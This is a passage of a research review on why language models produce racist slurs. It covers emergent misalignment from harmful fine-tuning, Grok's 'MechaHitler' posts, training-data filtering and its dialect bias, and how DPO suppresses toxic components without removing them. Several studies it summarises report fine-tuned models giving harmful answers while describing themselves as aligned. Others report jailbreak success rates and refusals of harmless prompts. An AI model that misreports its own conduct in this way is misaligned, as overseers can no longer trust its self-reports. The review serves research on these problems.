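Nadaf offers some of the strongest evidence that the relevant structure exists before harmful fine-tuning begins. In the experiment, Qwen2.5 14B processed identical answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Since the answers were the same, any difference in the activations had to come from the description of the speaker. The differences pointed in similar directions for four unrelated subjects. Removing those directions throughout a harmful fine-tuning run cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the prompt-derived directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

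However, the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it may have blocked training in general and not just a persona. The model had already been through post-training, so the experiment does not show that pretraining created the directions. The directions may also be hard to remove by changing the pretraining text, since all the models in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) developed emergent misalignment, including one pretrained on filtered text.

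Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, question whether fine-tuning brings out a coherent character at all. They asked four large models to answer a questionnaire about morality while playing 100 different people. Each answer was a rating from 0 to 5. The original GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers, compared with 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. The insecure-code versions also answered less consistently when asked the same question again in the same role.

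Costa and Vicente conclude that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to portray characters in general, perhaps as well as making the assistant darker. None of the four models lost a statistically detectable amount of accuracy on a test of general knowledge, so they had not become less capable across the board. But much of the change also followed harmless fine-tuning, with repeatability falling by 75% on average after training on insecure code and by 60% after secure code. If Costa and Vicente are right, some extreme statements about ethnic groups could come from a loss of nuance rather than from a consistently bigoted character.

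A model that has learned a consistently harmful character should also identify with a description of that character. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested this by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets. They showed each version descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled more. Versions trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned AI at least 96% of the time. Versions trained on insecure code, or on bad legal or security advice, chose the aligned AI every time. Yet when these last three versions answered each question ten times, at least one answer was harmful for 65% to 97% of the questions, depending on the dataset.

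The mismatch also appeared when the insecure-code version had to pick out its own answer from a pair. It chose correctly 97% of the time if the answer was harmless but only 14% of the time if it was very harmful. The persona account does not predict whether a model's self-description will match its behavior, because it can explain either result afterwards. It could explain a mismatch, for example, by supposing that the models had taken on the character of a hypocrite, who does harm and denies it. It is clearer that asking a chatbot whether it is racist is a poor test of whether it will produce racist text.

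In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) propose a different cause. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on false but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. Among the models trained on mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more wrong. The fine-tuned models repeated the false answers when they wrote freely but still gave the true ones a higher probability in multiple-choice questions. The researchers suspect that this inconsistency causes the misalignment.

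They also tried teaching each false fact in two ways. One dataset instructed the model to assert the fact, and the other described a world in which it was true. For 11 of 12 facts, the dataset with the instruction led to more misalignment. Measurements of eight persona traits in the training data, including evil and dishonesty, did not distinguish the two datasets. This is a real problem for predicting misalignment from persona measurements, but less of one for the idea that personas are involved, because a writer who keeps asserting what he knows to be false is also a recognisable character.

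### From harmful answers to racist ones

This research bears on racial slurs only indirectly. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. A racist joke might not meet that definition. None of their ten features has a label about race or religion. Weckauff and colleagues included questions about stereotypes and discrimination, but combined them with dangerous advice in a single harm score.

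Two tests come closer. In 2025 AE Studio, an American technology company, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and asked it more than 10,000 neutral, open-ended questions about the futures it preferred for various groups of people. Some of the answers were openly racist or antisemitic. The training examples were about software, so the hostility had spread beyond the subject of the training, as the persona account predicts. But every question named a group, which makes hostility to groups much easier to find than in ordinary requests, such as those for recipes, and a hostile answer doesn't necessarily contain a slur.

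The other test is a benchmark called EMERGE. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used it to measure eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including discrimination and abusive content. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and calculated

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every answer became bad. After training on insecure code, the models gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions from the original experiment, but their average shift on discrimination was 0.18. If 10% of a model's answers had been discriminatory before, a shift of that size would raise that to about 26%. Those eight questions can therefore miss the kind of change that matters for racist output.

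The benchmark grades discrimination by comparing the model's answer with a reference answer. A politely worded stereotype can therefore count, so the 0.18 should not be read as a rise in slurs. Insecure code was also the only one of the 13 datasets without a closely matched harmless version, which makes it harder to rule out an effect of training on code in general. The results also varied widely between models. Averaged over all the datasets, the shift in abusive content was 0.64 for Ministral 3 14B, which also lost some general ability, but 0.05 for Gemma 4 31B and zero for Qwen3.8 27B. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning method changed too little of the Qwen model to have much effect.

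Researchers could test this view directly by fine-tuning one copy of a model on insecure code and another on secure code, then giving both the same ordinary requests, requests that mention a group, and requests for racist jokes. They would count the slurs each copy uses separately from those it only mentions. If the persona account is right, the copy trained on insecure code should use more slurs even on ordinary requests. If the increase appeared only when users asked for racist jokes, weakened refusals would be a simpler explanation.

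### Does the account fit "MechaHitler"?

Grok's posts look like a clear example of a learned hateful character, with a villain's name, a villain's politics and a boastful tone. The restored instruction about not being afraid to offend people may have brought out that character. The jailbreak features in GPT-4o and Gemma 3 respond to requests for an uncensored character, so a similar feature in Grok might have responded to the instruction. Outsiders cannot check this because they do not have access to the model's activations.

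This would not be emergent misalignment, however, which requires further training. xAI says that the model was the same on July 7 and July 8, and that a change in context was enough to change its behavior. Context can have large effects of this kind, as Deshpande and colleagues found when they assigned personas to ChatGPT.

Training might have contributed. Musk had asked X users for politically incorrect statements, and many of those they sent were false. If xAI trained Grok on them, Grok would have been learning to assert claims that it had other grounds to reject, much like the models in *Knowingly Wrong*. But xAI has not disclosed whether it did, and training in June or early July would not explain why the worst posts came in one 16-hour period.

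The name "MechaHitler" is weak evidence that Grok had learned a hateful character, because a model can pick up such a label from a web search, as Grok 4 later did. The hateful content could have come from the model's training text and the instruction to match a thread's tone, without a learned persona. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, was not surprised by the content, given the unfiltered text that such models learn from.

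The two explanations predict different behavior. If Grok was only imitating hostile threads, its answers to calm questions about medicine or money should have stayed normal on July 8. If a villainous persona had taken over, some of those answers should have become malicious too. Reporters collected the posts about Jews and Hitler, but nobody has published a comparison of Grok's answers on unrelated subjects during those hours. xAI could still make that comparison by running the old model with the old instructions.

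## Does removing hateful text from the training data stop the slurs?

Base models write less toxic text when hateful text is deleted from their training data. But several experiments suggest that a model trained on little hateful text is harder to make safe afterwards. Common filters also delete a disproportionate amount of writing by and about minorities.

### What each explanation predicts

The training-text view predicts a large fall in slurs from the base model, though not to zero. In the earlier invented example, hateful forums supplied 1% of the text, and a hostile passage raised the chance that the next word was a slur to 1.7%. Suppose that a filter removes nine-tenths of the forum pages, so that they supply 0.1%. After the same passage, the chance that the text comes from such a forum is

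(0.001 × 50) / (0.001 × 50 + 0.999) ≈ 0.048,

and the slur's probability is

0.048 × 0.05 + 0.952 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.0024,

or about 0.24%, a seventh of the earlier figure. The slur survives because the filter missed some pages and because other writers quote it. Subtler prejudice would survive too, since, as Resnik argued, no list of words can pick it out.

People who blame the developer's instructions and tuning would expect filtering the training data to help less. If they are right, a filtered and an unfiltered model should be about equally polite after the same careful post-training. If users are the cause, filtering should not stop someone who pastes hateful text into the prompt and asks for more, because the model can copy language from the prompt that it never learned in training.

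The persona view leads to no clear prediction. Without hateful speakers in its training text, a model might have no hateful character to take on. But it might also need examples of such speakers to keep their voice separate from the assistant's. Testing this directly would mean adding or removing the villainous web pages that Vetter and colleagues found and repeating the pretraining, which they could not afford.

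### Filtering by toxicity score

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models for *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) to test how the choice of training text affects a model. Each had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns. For the toxicity tests, they took a version of C4 without its usual blocklist and deleted every page that scored above a chosen threshold on Perspective.

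The stricter the filter, the less toxic text the models produced. But the models became worse at recognising toxic text, even after the researchers fine-tuned each one for that task. They also did worse at most kinds of question answering. A filter set at 0.95 kept 98% of the text and left the average question-answering score almost unchanged. At 0.5 it kept 76% and the average fell by 2.0%, and at 0.3 it kept 61% and the average fell by 2.7%.

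One of Longpre and colleagues' own results is evidence against their suggestion that the models might have done worse simply because they had less text to learn from. When they deleted the *least* toxic 8% of the text instead, the average rose by 1.7%, and the models became the best of all at recognising toxicity. This is probably because Perspective gives high toxicity scores to a lot of good writing. In another collection, the Pile, books were the most toxic source because of their strong language and sex scenes, but they also ranked among the best for quality.

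The text that remains in the collection also matters. When the team removed Wikipedia, about 2% of the Pile, the model's toxicity on harmless openings rose from 45.4 to 49.4. This fits the training-text view that output depends on the whole mixture, not just the worst pages.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were small and had no safety training when tested for toxicity. Perspective also both filtered the training data and scored the models' output, so the scores may exaggerate the improvement.

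*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) used a small training collection in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Dropping those sentences significantly reduced the model's measured bias and slightly harmed its performance. Dropping the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance about as much but reduced bias less. The greater reduction in bias therefore came from the content of the deleted sentences, although the test measured bias, not slurs.

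### Adding 4chan text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, ran the opposite experiment, adding hateful text to a clean collection to test whether the model became easier to control later. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed set of roughly 20 billion tokens of C4 text, plus 4chan posts in proportions from 0% to 25%, in steps of five percentage points. The posts came from the /pol/ dataset that Kilcher used for GPT-4chan. Because the clean text stayed the same, no model lost useful material, and the team trained each version twice to reduce the effect of chance.

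The reasoning behind the experiment concerns how a model stores concepts. It has to represent far more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. Li and colleagues call this overlap entanglement and measure it for concept i as

E(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over every other concept j,

where vᵢ is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. A value of 0 means that the direction is at right angles to all the others. A value of 1 means that it lies along the same line as another. If toxicity were entangled with informality, for example, suppressing one would also suppress the other.

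The researchers first trained tiny networks with four dimensions on twelve artificial patterns. The directions for rare patterns were more entangled than those for the others. Adding examples of the rare patterns reduced their entanglement towards the average for the others. The researchers suspected that toxicity is similarly rare in cleaned web text, and that more toxic examples would give it a more distinct direction.

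To check this in Olmo-1B, they trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. Each probe was trained to classify ToxiGen statements as toxic or not, using one of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information between words. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher with 25% 4chan text in the training data than with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The gain was small, but more heads also had unusually high accuracy, and steering relies on those heads.

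The team then tried to make the models less toxic. They steered 30 attention heads away from toxicity while the model wrote, testing three strengths of steering. They also tried a prompt that asked for respectful output, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. Perspective scored the toxicity of the responses from 0 to 100, using 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. The table compares the model trained on clean text with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. The loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so a higher loss means the treatment did more damage.

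| Treatment | ToxiGen: clean | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: clean | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan | Loss: clean | Loss: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
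| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model, as the training-text view predicts, but it was less toxic after every treatment. Li and colleagues argue that reading more abuse makes a base model imitate it more, but also gives the model a clearer internal representation of abuse, which later treatment can suppress with fewer side effects. With steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text rose to 10% and then climbed again, though it stayed below the clean model's level. With fine-tuning and DPO, toxicity was lowest at 10% or 15%. The experiments do not establish why the trend reverses.

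The clean model, trained on C4 alone, still scored 41.40 on ToxiGen, even though C4's builders had already used a blocklist to remove pages. Many of ToxiGen's prompts are hateful themselves, so a model can respond with similar text even if its training data contained very little hateful text.

### How much the 4chan result proves

With supervised fine-tuning, the 4chan model's advantage was only about two points on each test, but with DPO it was 11 points on ToxiGen and 17 on RealToxicityPrompts.

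Steering at the same strength raised the 4chan model's loss more than the clean model's, so it is fairer to compare them at similar loss. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one led to about the same loss (2.85 and 2.88). At those settings, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33). The team had trained probes on ToxiGen statements, and if the steering used those probes, this could be one reason the ToxiGen results look better.

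The models may also have learned to treat the names of groups, as well as insults, as toxic. Li and colleagues listed the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction, and counted about 6 toxic ones for the clean model and 11 for a 4chan model. The 4chan model's list includes "Jew" and "Jews", and the clean model's includes "Gay". Steering a model away from such a direction might make it avoid discussing Jews as well as abusing them.

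The team also attacked the models with an automated jailbreak on 200 harmful requests. Without steering, the jailbreak succeeded about 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, it succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model. That difference is 15 requests and could be due to chance.

Li and colleagues treat 4chan as almost completely toxic, although most posts in that dataset did not score above 0.5 on Perspective. Some of the benefit might therefore come from informal or varied language in general. The models were also tiny by current standards, and they scored only 31% to 33% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing gives 25%. The researchers advise developers to find the right share of toxic text by experiment, and they used 25% toxic text only to be sure of passing the best point. With open-weight models, anyone can turn off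 the steering and get a more abusive model than filtering would have produced.

### Training only on the safest text

An experiment with a real filter produced a similar result. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of them. All the models then received safety training, after which nearly all refused harmful requests. Because even harmless extra training tends to weaken refusals, the researchers trained them further on school mathematics problems and counted how often the models complied with harmful requests.

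| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages rated 0, plus rewritten versions of pages rated 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

So filtering alone made the model slightly worse, while training it on text that presented harmful subjects with explanations or refusals made it better. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model does not learn how to respond to unsafe text if it has never seen any. They reduced the rate to about 8% by also inserting a warning marker into harmful passages during pretraining, then having the model avoid continuations likely to lead to that marker.

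*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. With ordinary sampling, base models trained only on safe data were the least safe, and base models first trained on the safety material 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were the safest.

The refusal dialogues in *Safety Pretraining* covered harassment and discrimination, but the test combined all kinds of harmful requests, so helping with fraud counted the same as writing racist abuse. The figures therefore support a general point about exposure and do not show how often any of these models would produce a slur.

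### Why filtering works better for biology

Filtering can work very well for other subjects. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on data from which text that might help someone make a biological weapon had been removed. They knew much less about that subject than unfiltered models and performed as well on others. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing material, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

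O'Brien and colleagues speculate about why this filtering succeeded when toxicity filters had not. They suggest that filtering can remove precise knowledge found in a small set of documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. A model needs no special information to be insulting, whereas it cannot guess the details of a laboratory method.

A slur combines a piece of knowledge, the word itself, with contempt for a group. A model that had never come across an obscure slur would be very unlikely to produce it, but could still demean the same group in ordinary words. It would also fail to recognise the slur when a user wrote it. And a user could supply the missing word, just as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. That result is consistent with the user-based explanation.

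*Alignment Pretraining* also found that adding good examples worked better than deletion, in this case with text about AI systems. When its base models had to choose between a well-behaved and a badly behaved action for an AI, the one trained on ordinary text chose badly 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%, while adding stories and articles about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9%. After identical post-training, the model with the added good examples still chose badly much less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Even the model trained on extra stories about badly behaved AIs chose badly less often than the ordinary one, which resembles Li and colleagues' result with 4chan. According to Vetter and colleagues, another 2026 study, *Model Spec Midtraining* by Chloe Li and colleagues, also adds curated text late in pretraining. It aims to improve how alignment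 training generalises.

Neither *Deep Ignorance* nor *Alignment Pretraining* measured hate speech. Their results bear on slurs only if models learn racist habits the same way they learn biology or ideas about AI. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) is more relevant because it rewrites hate speech about race, religion and other characteristics and tests the resulting models on ToxiGen. But it uses the rewritten text to fine-tune Qwen models that had already been through ordinary pretraining, so it cannot show what would happen if a model had never been trained on the original hate speech.

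Developers still filter training data, though often for things other than hateful text. According to *Toxicity of the Commons*, the developers of Gopher, a 2021 model, used Google SafeSearch, which mainly removes pornography. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a new language model, mentions filters for sexual content and personal data and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that companies share filters for material such as child sexual abuse images and bioweapon protocols, because no developer gains from having such material. If Li and colleagues are right, this reasoning does not extend to hateful text, because a developer may gain something from keeping it.

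### Whose writing the filters remove

Deleting hateful text is harder to defend because filters also delete other text. Dodge and colleagues found in 2021 that C4's blocklist removed a disproportionate amount of African American Language, and Deas and colleagues later confirmed this. They found that the blocklist cut C4 from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of about 8%, but cut the documents that a classifier identified as African American Language from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%.

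The second figure is rough, because native speakers who checked a sample found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The blocklist also changed which features remained. Sentences that omit "is", as in "he running", were the most common type before filtering and far less prominent afterwards.

Two other studies from 2021, by Xu and colleagues and by Welbl and colleagues, found that detoxification made models perform worse on African American English. A developer who detoxifies a model to prevent insults to Black people may therefore make it work less well for some of them.

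Filters that use classifiers can make the same mistake without a word list. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the reasons. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Part of the problem came from the people who labelled the examples, who called a tweet offensive less often when the researchers told them its likely dialect. Sap and colleagues later found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A filter that learns from such labels could delete harmless text in African American English and keep some racist text.

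### Whether newer filters avoid this

Newer filters have not solved the problem for dialect. Among the 16 that Deas and colleagues tested, the preference for White Mainstream English was strongest in social media texts and song lyrics. About 0.03% of documents in FineWeb, a 2024 dataset, contained African American Language. In FineWeb-Edu, a version restricted to educational pages, the share was 0.0009%, about a thirtieth as much. The educational filter was not designed to remove hatred, but it has much the same effect on the dialect. Maini and colleagues used FineWeb-Edu as part of their starting material, so even a careful safety method can leave the dialect underrepresented.

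More text in African American Language would not automatically be an improvement, however. Deas and colleagues found that more than a quarter of the texts in the dialect in C4 may be unsuitable for a model to imitate and may reinforce stereotypes. Some texts that resembled the dialect were posts by corporate social media accounts.

The evidence on text *about* minorities is more mixed. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four filters on Common Crawl sentences that mentioned gender or regional origin. Two were word lists, one of slurs and one of mostly sexual terms from C4's blocklist. The other two were classifiers, one from the builders of the Dolma dataset and the other HateBERT, which was trained on text from banned Reddit communities.

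The sexual word list had the most obvious problems. It flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people, against 48.5% for people who are not transgender, and 99.3% of sentences that mentioned Central Americans. Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1% of the sentences about Central Americans, and HateBERT flagged 0.4%. A developer could avoid some of the worst errors by dropping this old blocklist. The slur list flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than others because it lacks words specific to transgender people. The researchers calculated all these rates on sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, which makes the rates higher. They are useful for comparing filters and groups, but they do not show how much ordinary text each filter would delete.

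The filters were more selective, but they still missed hateful text. Of 257,210 sentences that all four had passed, a separate safety model marked 2,948 as toxic or demeaning. The researchers also report that the filters often missed explicit hate speech. Two human annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences they reviewed. That figure probably overstates the general error rate, because the sample was chosen to include many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The audit did not test dialect or compare racial groups as such.

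Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful pages instead of deleting them, but rewriting can also lose information. One page, which a strict filter might have discarded, was about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. Their program turned it into a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. The published excerpt explains that racism was involved but omits the city and the year. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* found that rewriting toxic sentences reduced bias surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewriting model added its own biases.

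## Does safety training remove the tendency or hide it?

Filters leave some hateful text in the training data, so developers rely heavily on post-training to keep slurs out of a chatbot's answers. Post-trained models produce far fewer slurs than base models. But experiments on small models suggest that the training mostly teaches a model to bypass the components that produce abuse, which remain in place. Post-training also does little to reduce prejudice that a model shows without any mention of race, and it leads some models to refuse harmless requests that involve minorities.

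### How post-training makes slurs rare

Safety training usually begins with people or other models writing good answers to thousands of requests, including polite refusals of hateful ones. Developers then fine-tune the base model to predict those answers word by word.

In the next step, a rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The rater may be a person or, in Constitutional AI, a model that applies written rules. In the classic version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. If raters consistently reject slurs, answers that contain them get low scores and become rare.

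Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. For each pair, it reduces

loss = −log σ(β log P − β log N).

P is the probability that the new model gives the preferred answer, divided by the probability that the original model gives it. N is the same ratio for the rejected answer. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how much the ratios count. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If β is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of a polite answer and cuts the probability of an abusive one to a hundredth of what it was, the loss falls to about 0.46.

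The formula contains only the probabilities of answers. Training can lower the loss by removing whatever produces the abuse or by teaching the model not to activate it, and the formula scores both equally.

Many companies add a filter, a separate program that checks the user's request or the model's answer and blocks it if necessary. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) describes such filters as flexible but costly to run and often not very effective. A filter doesn't change the language model, so it can only hide the tendency.

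The same is true of DExperts, a method that Surana and colleagues tested on GPT-2. It runs two more copies of the model alongside the original, an "expert" fine-tuned on harmless comments and an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on toxic ones. The probability of each next word becomes proportional to

P(original) × [P(expert) / P(anti-expert)]^α,

so a word that the anti-expert favours becomes less likely. In the test, α was 1.5. The share of toxic continuations fell from 4.2% to zero on a subset of RealToxicityPrompts, but 1.5% of continuations of ToxiGen prompts still counted as toxic. The true figure is probably higher, because Perspective did the scoring and it misses most of ToxiGen's politely worded hatred. The method also took ten times as long to generate each text.

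### How rare slurs become

One of the largest independent tests is *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), in which Al Hasan and Biswas collected more than seven million responses from 21 post-trained open-weight models. They measured how often each model produced unsafe text in reply to a harmful prompt, and how often it refused a harmless one. The table shows some of their results on OR-Bench, a benchmark covering many kinds of harm.

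| Model | Unsafe replies to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 7B | 0.00% | 9.47% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.30% | 11.12% |
| Airavata 7B | 11.70% | 40.70% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 29.71% | 0.26% |

Al Hasan and Biswas compared three generations of small Llama models and found that they gave unsafe replies to ToxiGen's hateful prompts less than 0.12% of the time. This is very hard to reconcile with *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, which rated 34% to 40% of responses to ToxiGen prompts as toxic, also in small post-trained models. Differences in scoring and prompt wording probably explain most of the gap. Al Hasan and Biswas used two other language models as judges, which agreed well about refusals but much less about harm. They also took only each model's most likely answer, which leaves out rare failures that appear with random sampling.

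Language models often refuse when a user directly asks for abusive text, but not always. Khorramrouz and Levy asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B for text demeaning 41 groups, and at least 72% of the responses were outright refusals.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and none was a leading model by late 2026. Prompts chosen to provoke failures also cannot show how often slurs appear in ordinary conversation. The figures do support the narrower conclusion that good post-training can nearly eliminate unsafe replies to hateful prompts, even in a small model.

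### What preference training changes inside a model

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked at what DPO had changed inside GPT-2 medium. They concentrated on its feed-forward layers, which contain thousands of small components. Each component has a trigger direction kᵢ and an output direction vᵢ. If x is the list of activations entering the layer, the layer adds

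Σ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ).

The function f is close to zero unless x points in roughly the same direction as kᵢ. A component therefore does almost nothing until the right context triggers it, and then its output makes certain words more likely.

To find the components involved in abuse, the team trained a probe on about 562,000 online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. They then looked for the components whose output directions were closest to the probe's. These components mainly promoted swearwords, sexual terms and general insults. Subtracting the output direction of one of them from the model's activations reduced the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 especially provocative prompts, so the components contributed to the abuse.

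The team then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, and the score fell to 0.208. The weights had barely changed, and the toxic components still had practically the same triggers and outputs. But many tiny changes in earlier layers had added up to a shift in x, which now triggered those components less often. The researchers brought the score back to 0.458 by adjusting a handful of components, without retraining. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the ability to produce toxic text, not removed it. They suspect this happens because the training penalises large departures from the original model.

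The bypass explains only part of the improvement, however. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) repeated the analysis on several models. Setting only the toxic components of each pre-DPO model to their post-DPO activity levels reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the fall in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of the fall must have come from changes elsewhere. This weakens the claim about which components matter, but it is not evidence that the models have lost the ability to produce toxic text.

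GPT-2 medium is tiny by current standards, and its training in this study was much lighter than a commercial assistant's. The example words that Lee and colleagues list also don't show how the model stores racial slurs in particular. Still, their result shows that toxic output can drop sharply while the model's weights barely change, so a low toxicity score alone cannot show that training has removed anything.

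### Hofmann and colleagues' dialect test

The best-known evidence that prejudice survives safety training concerns judgements about people, not insults. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) borrowed a method from linguistics in which listeners hear two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave 12 models tweets in African American English or Standardized American English and asked what the writers were like, without ever mentioning race. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart began "I am so happy".

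The researchers used 2,019 tweets with translations of the same meaning, which isolate the effect of dialect. They also used unrelated tweets in each dialect, which are more realistic because people's topics differ too. The results were similar. For the translated pairs, an adjective's link to African American English is the average of

log [P(adjective | African American English) / P(adjective | Standardized American English)].

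For instance, if "lazy" had a probability of 0.002 after the first version of a tweet and 0.001 after the second, that pair would contribute about 0.69.

The adjectives came from a series of studies, begun in 1933, in which Americans chose words to describe ethnic groups. The top five for African Americans that year were "lazy", "ignorant", "musical", "religious" and "stupid". The preprint of the language model study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists the top five overt adjectives each model gave when asked about African Americans by name, and the top five covert ones it gave in response to dialect alone.

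| Model | Human feedback | Overt | Covert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-3 | No | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | Yes | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

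Hofmann and colleagues describe the covert stereotypes as more negative than any researchers have recorded in people, but this comparison needs some care because the methods differ. Their score ranks adjectives by how much more likely they are after one dialect than after the other, so a word can rank first while remaining improbable after both. The people in 1933 chose the words they thought fitted best.

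The bias also affected decisions. The models were less likely to link speakers of African American English with any job at all. The jobs with the weakest links to the dialect, such as psychologist, professor and economist, mostly require a degree, while those with the strongest included cook, soldier and guard. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a statement in one dialect or the other, the models convicted speakers of African American English 68.7% of the time and speakers of the standard variety 62.1% of the time. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder and asked for a sentence of life or death, the models chose death 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for the standard variety. The researchers acknowledge that these tasks are constructed, and no real court works this way. They worry more about uses such as software that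 screens job applicants' social media posts.

The team also tested other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and deliberately garbled text, and found that a general bias against non-standard English did not explain the stereotypes.

### Hidden prejudice or untreated prejudice?

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback, to isolate the effect of safety training. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the overt adjectives rose from −0.22 to 1.05. The average for the covert adjectives rose from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could be due to chance. Larger models also showed less overt and more covert prejudice than smaller ones. The researchers conclude that human feedback teaches models to conceal their racism.

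Safety training may have left the model's associations with dialect unchanged rather than concealed them. The same paper notes that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally, so training may have changed only the associations it targeted. A model could then have two partly separate habits, one about the words "African American" and one about grammar and spelling. The danger is the same in either case, because a company that tests only what a model writes when someone mentions race will miss the second habit. But the remedy might be simpler if nothing is concealed, since developers could start by adding the missing examples.

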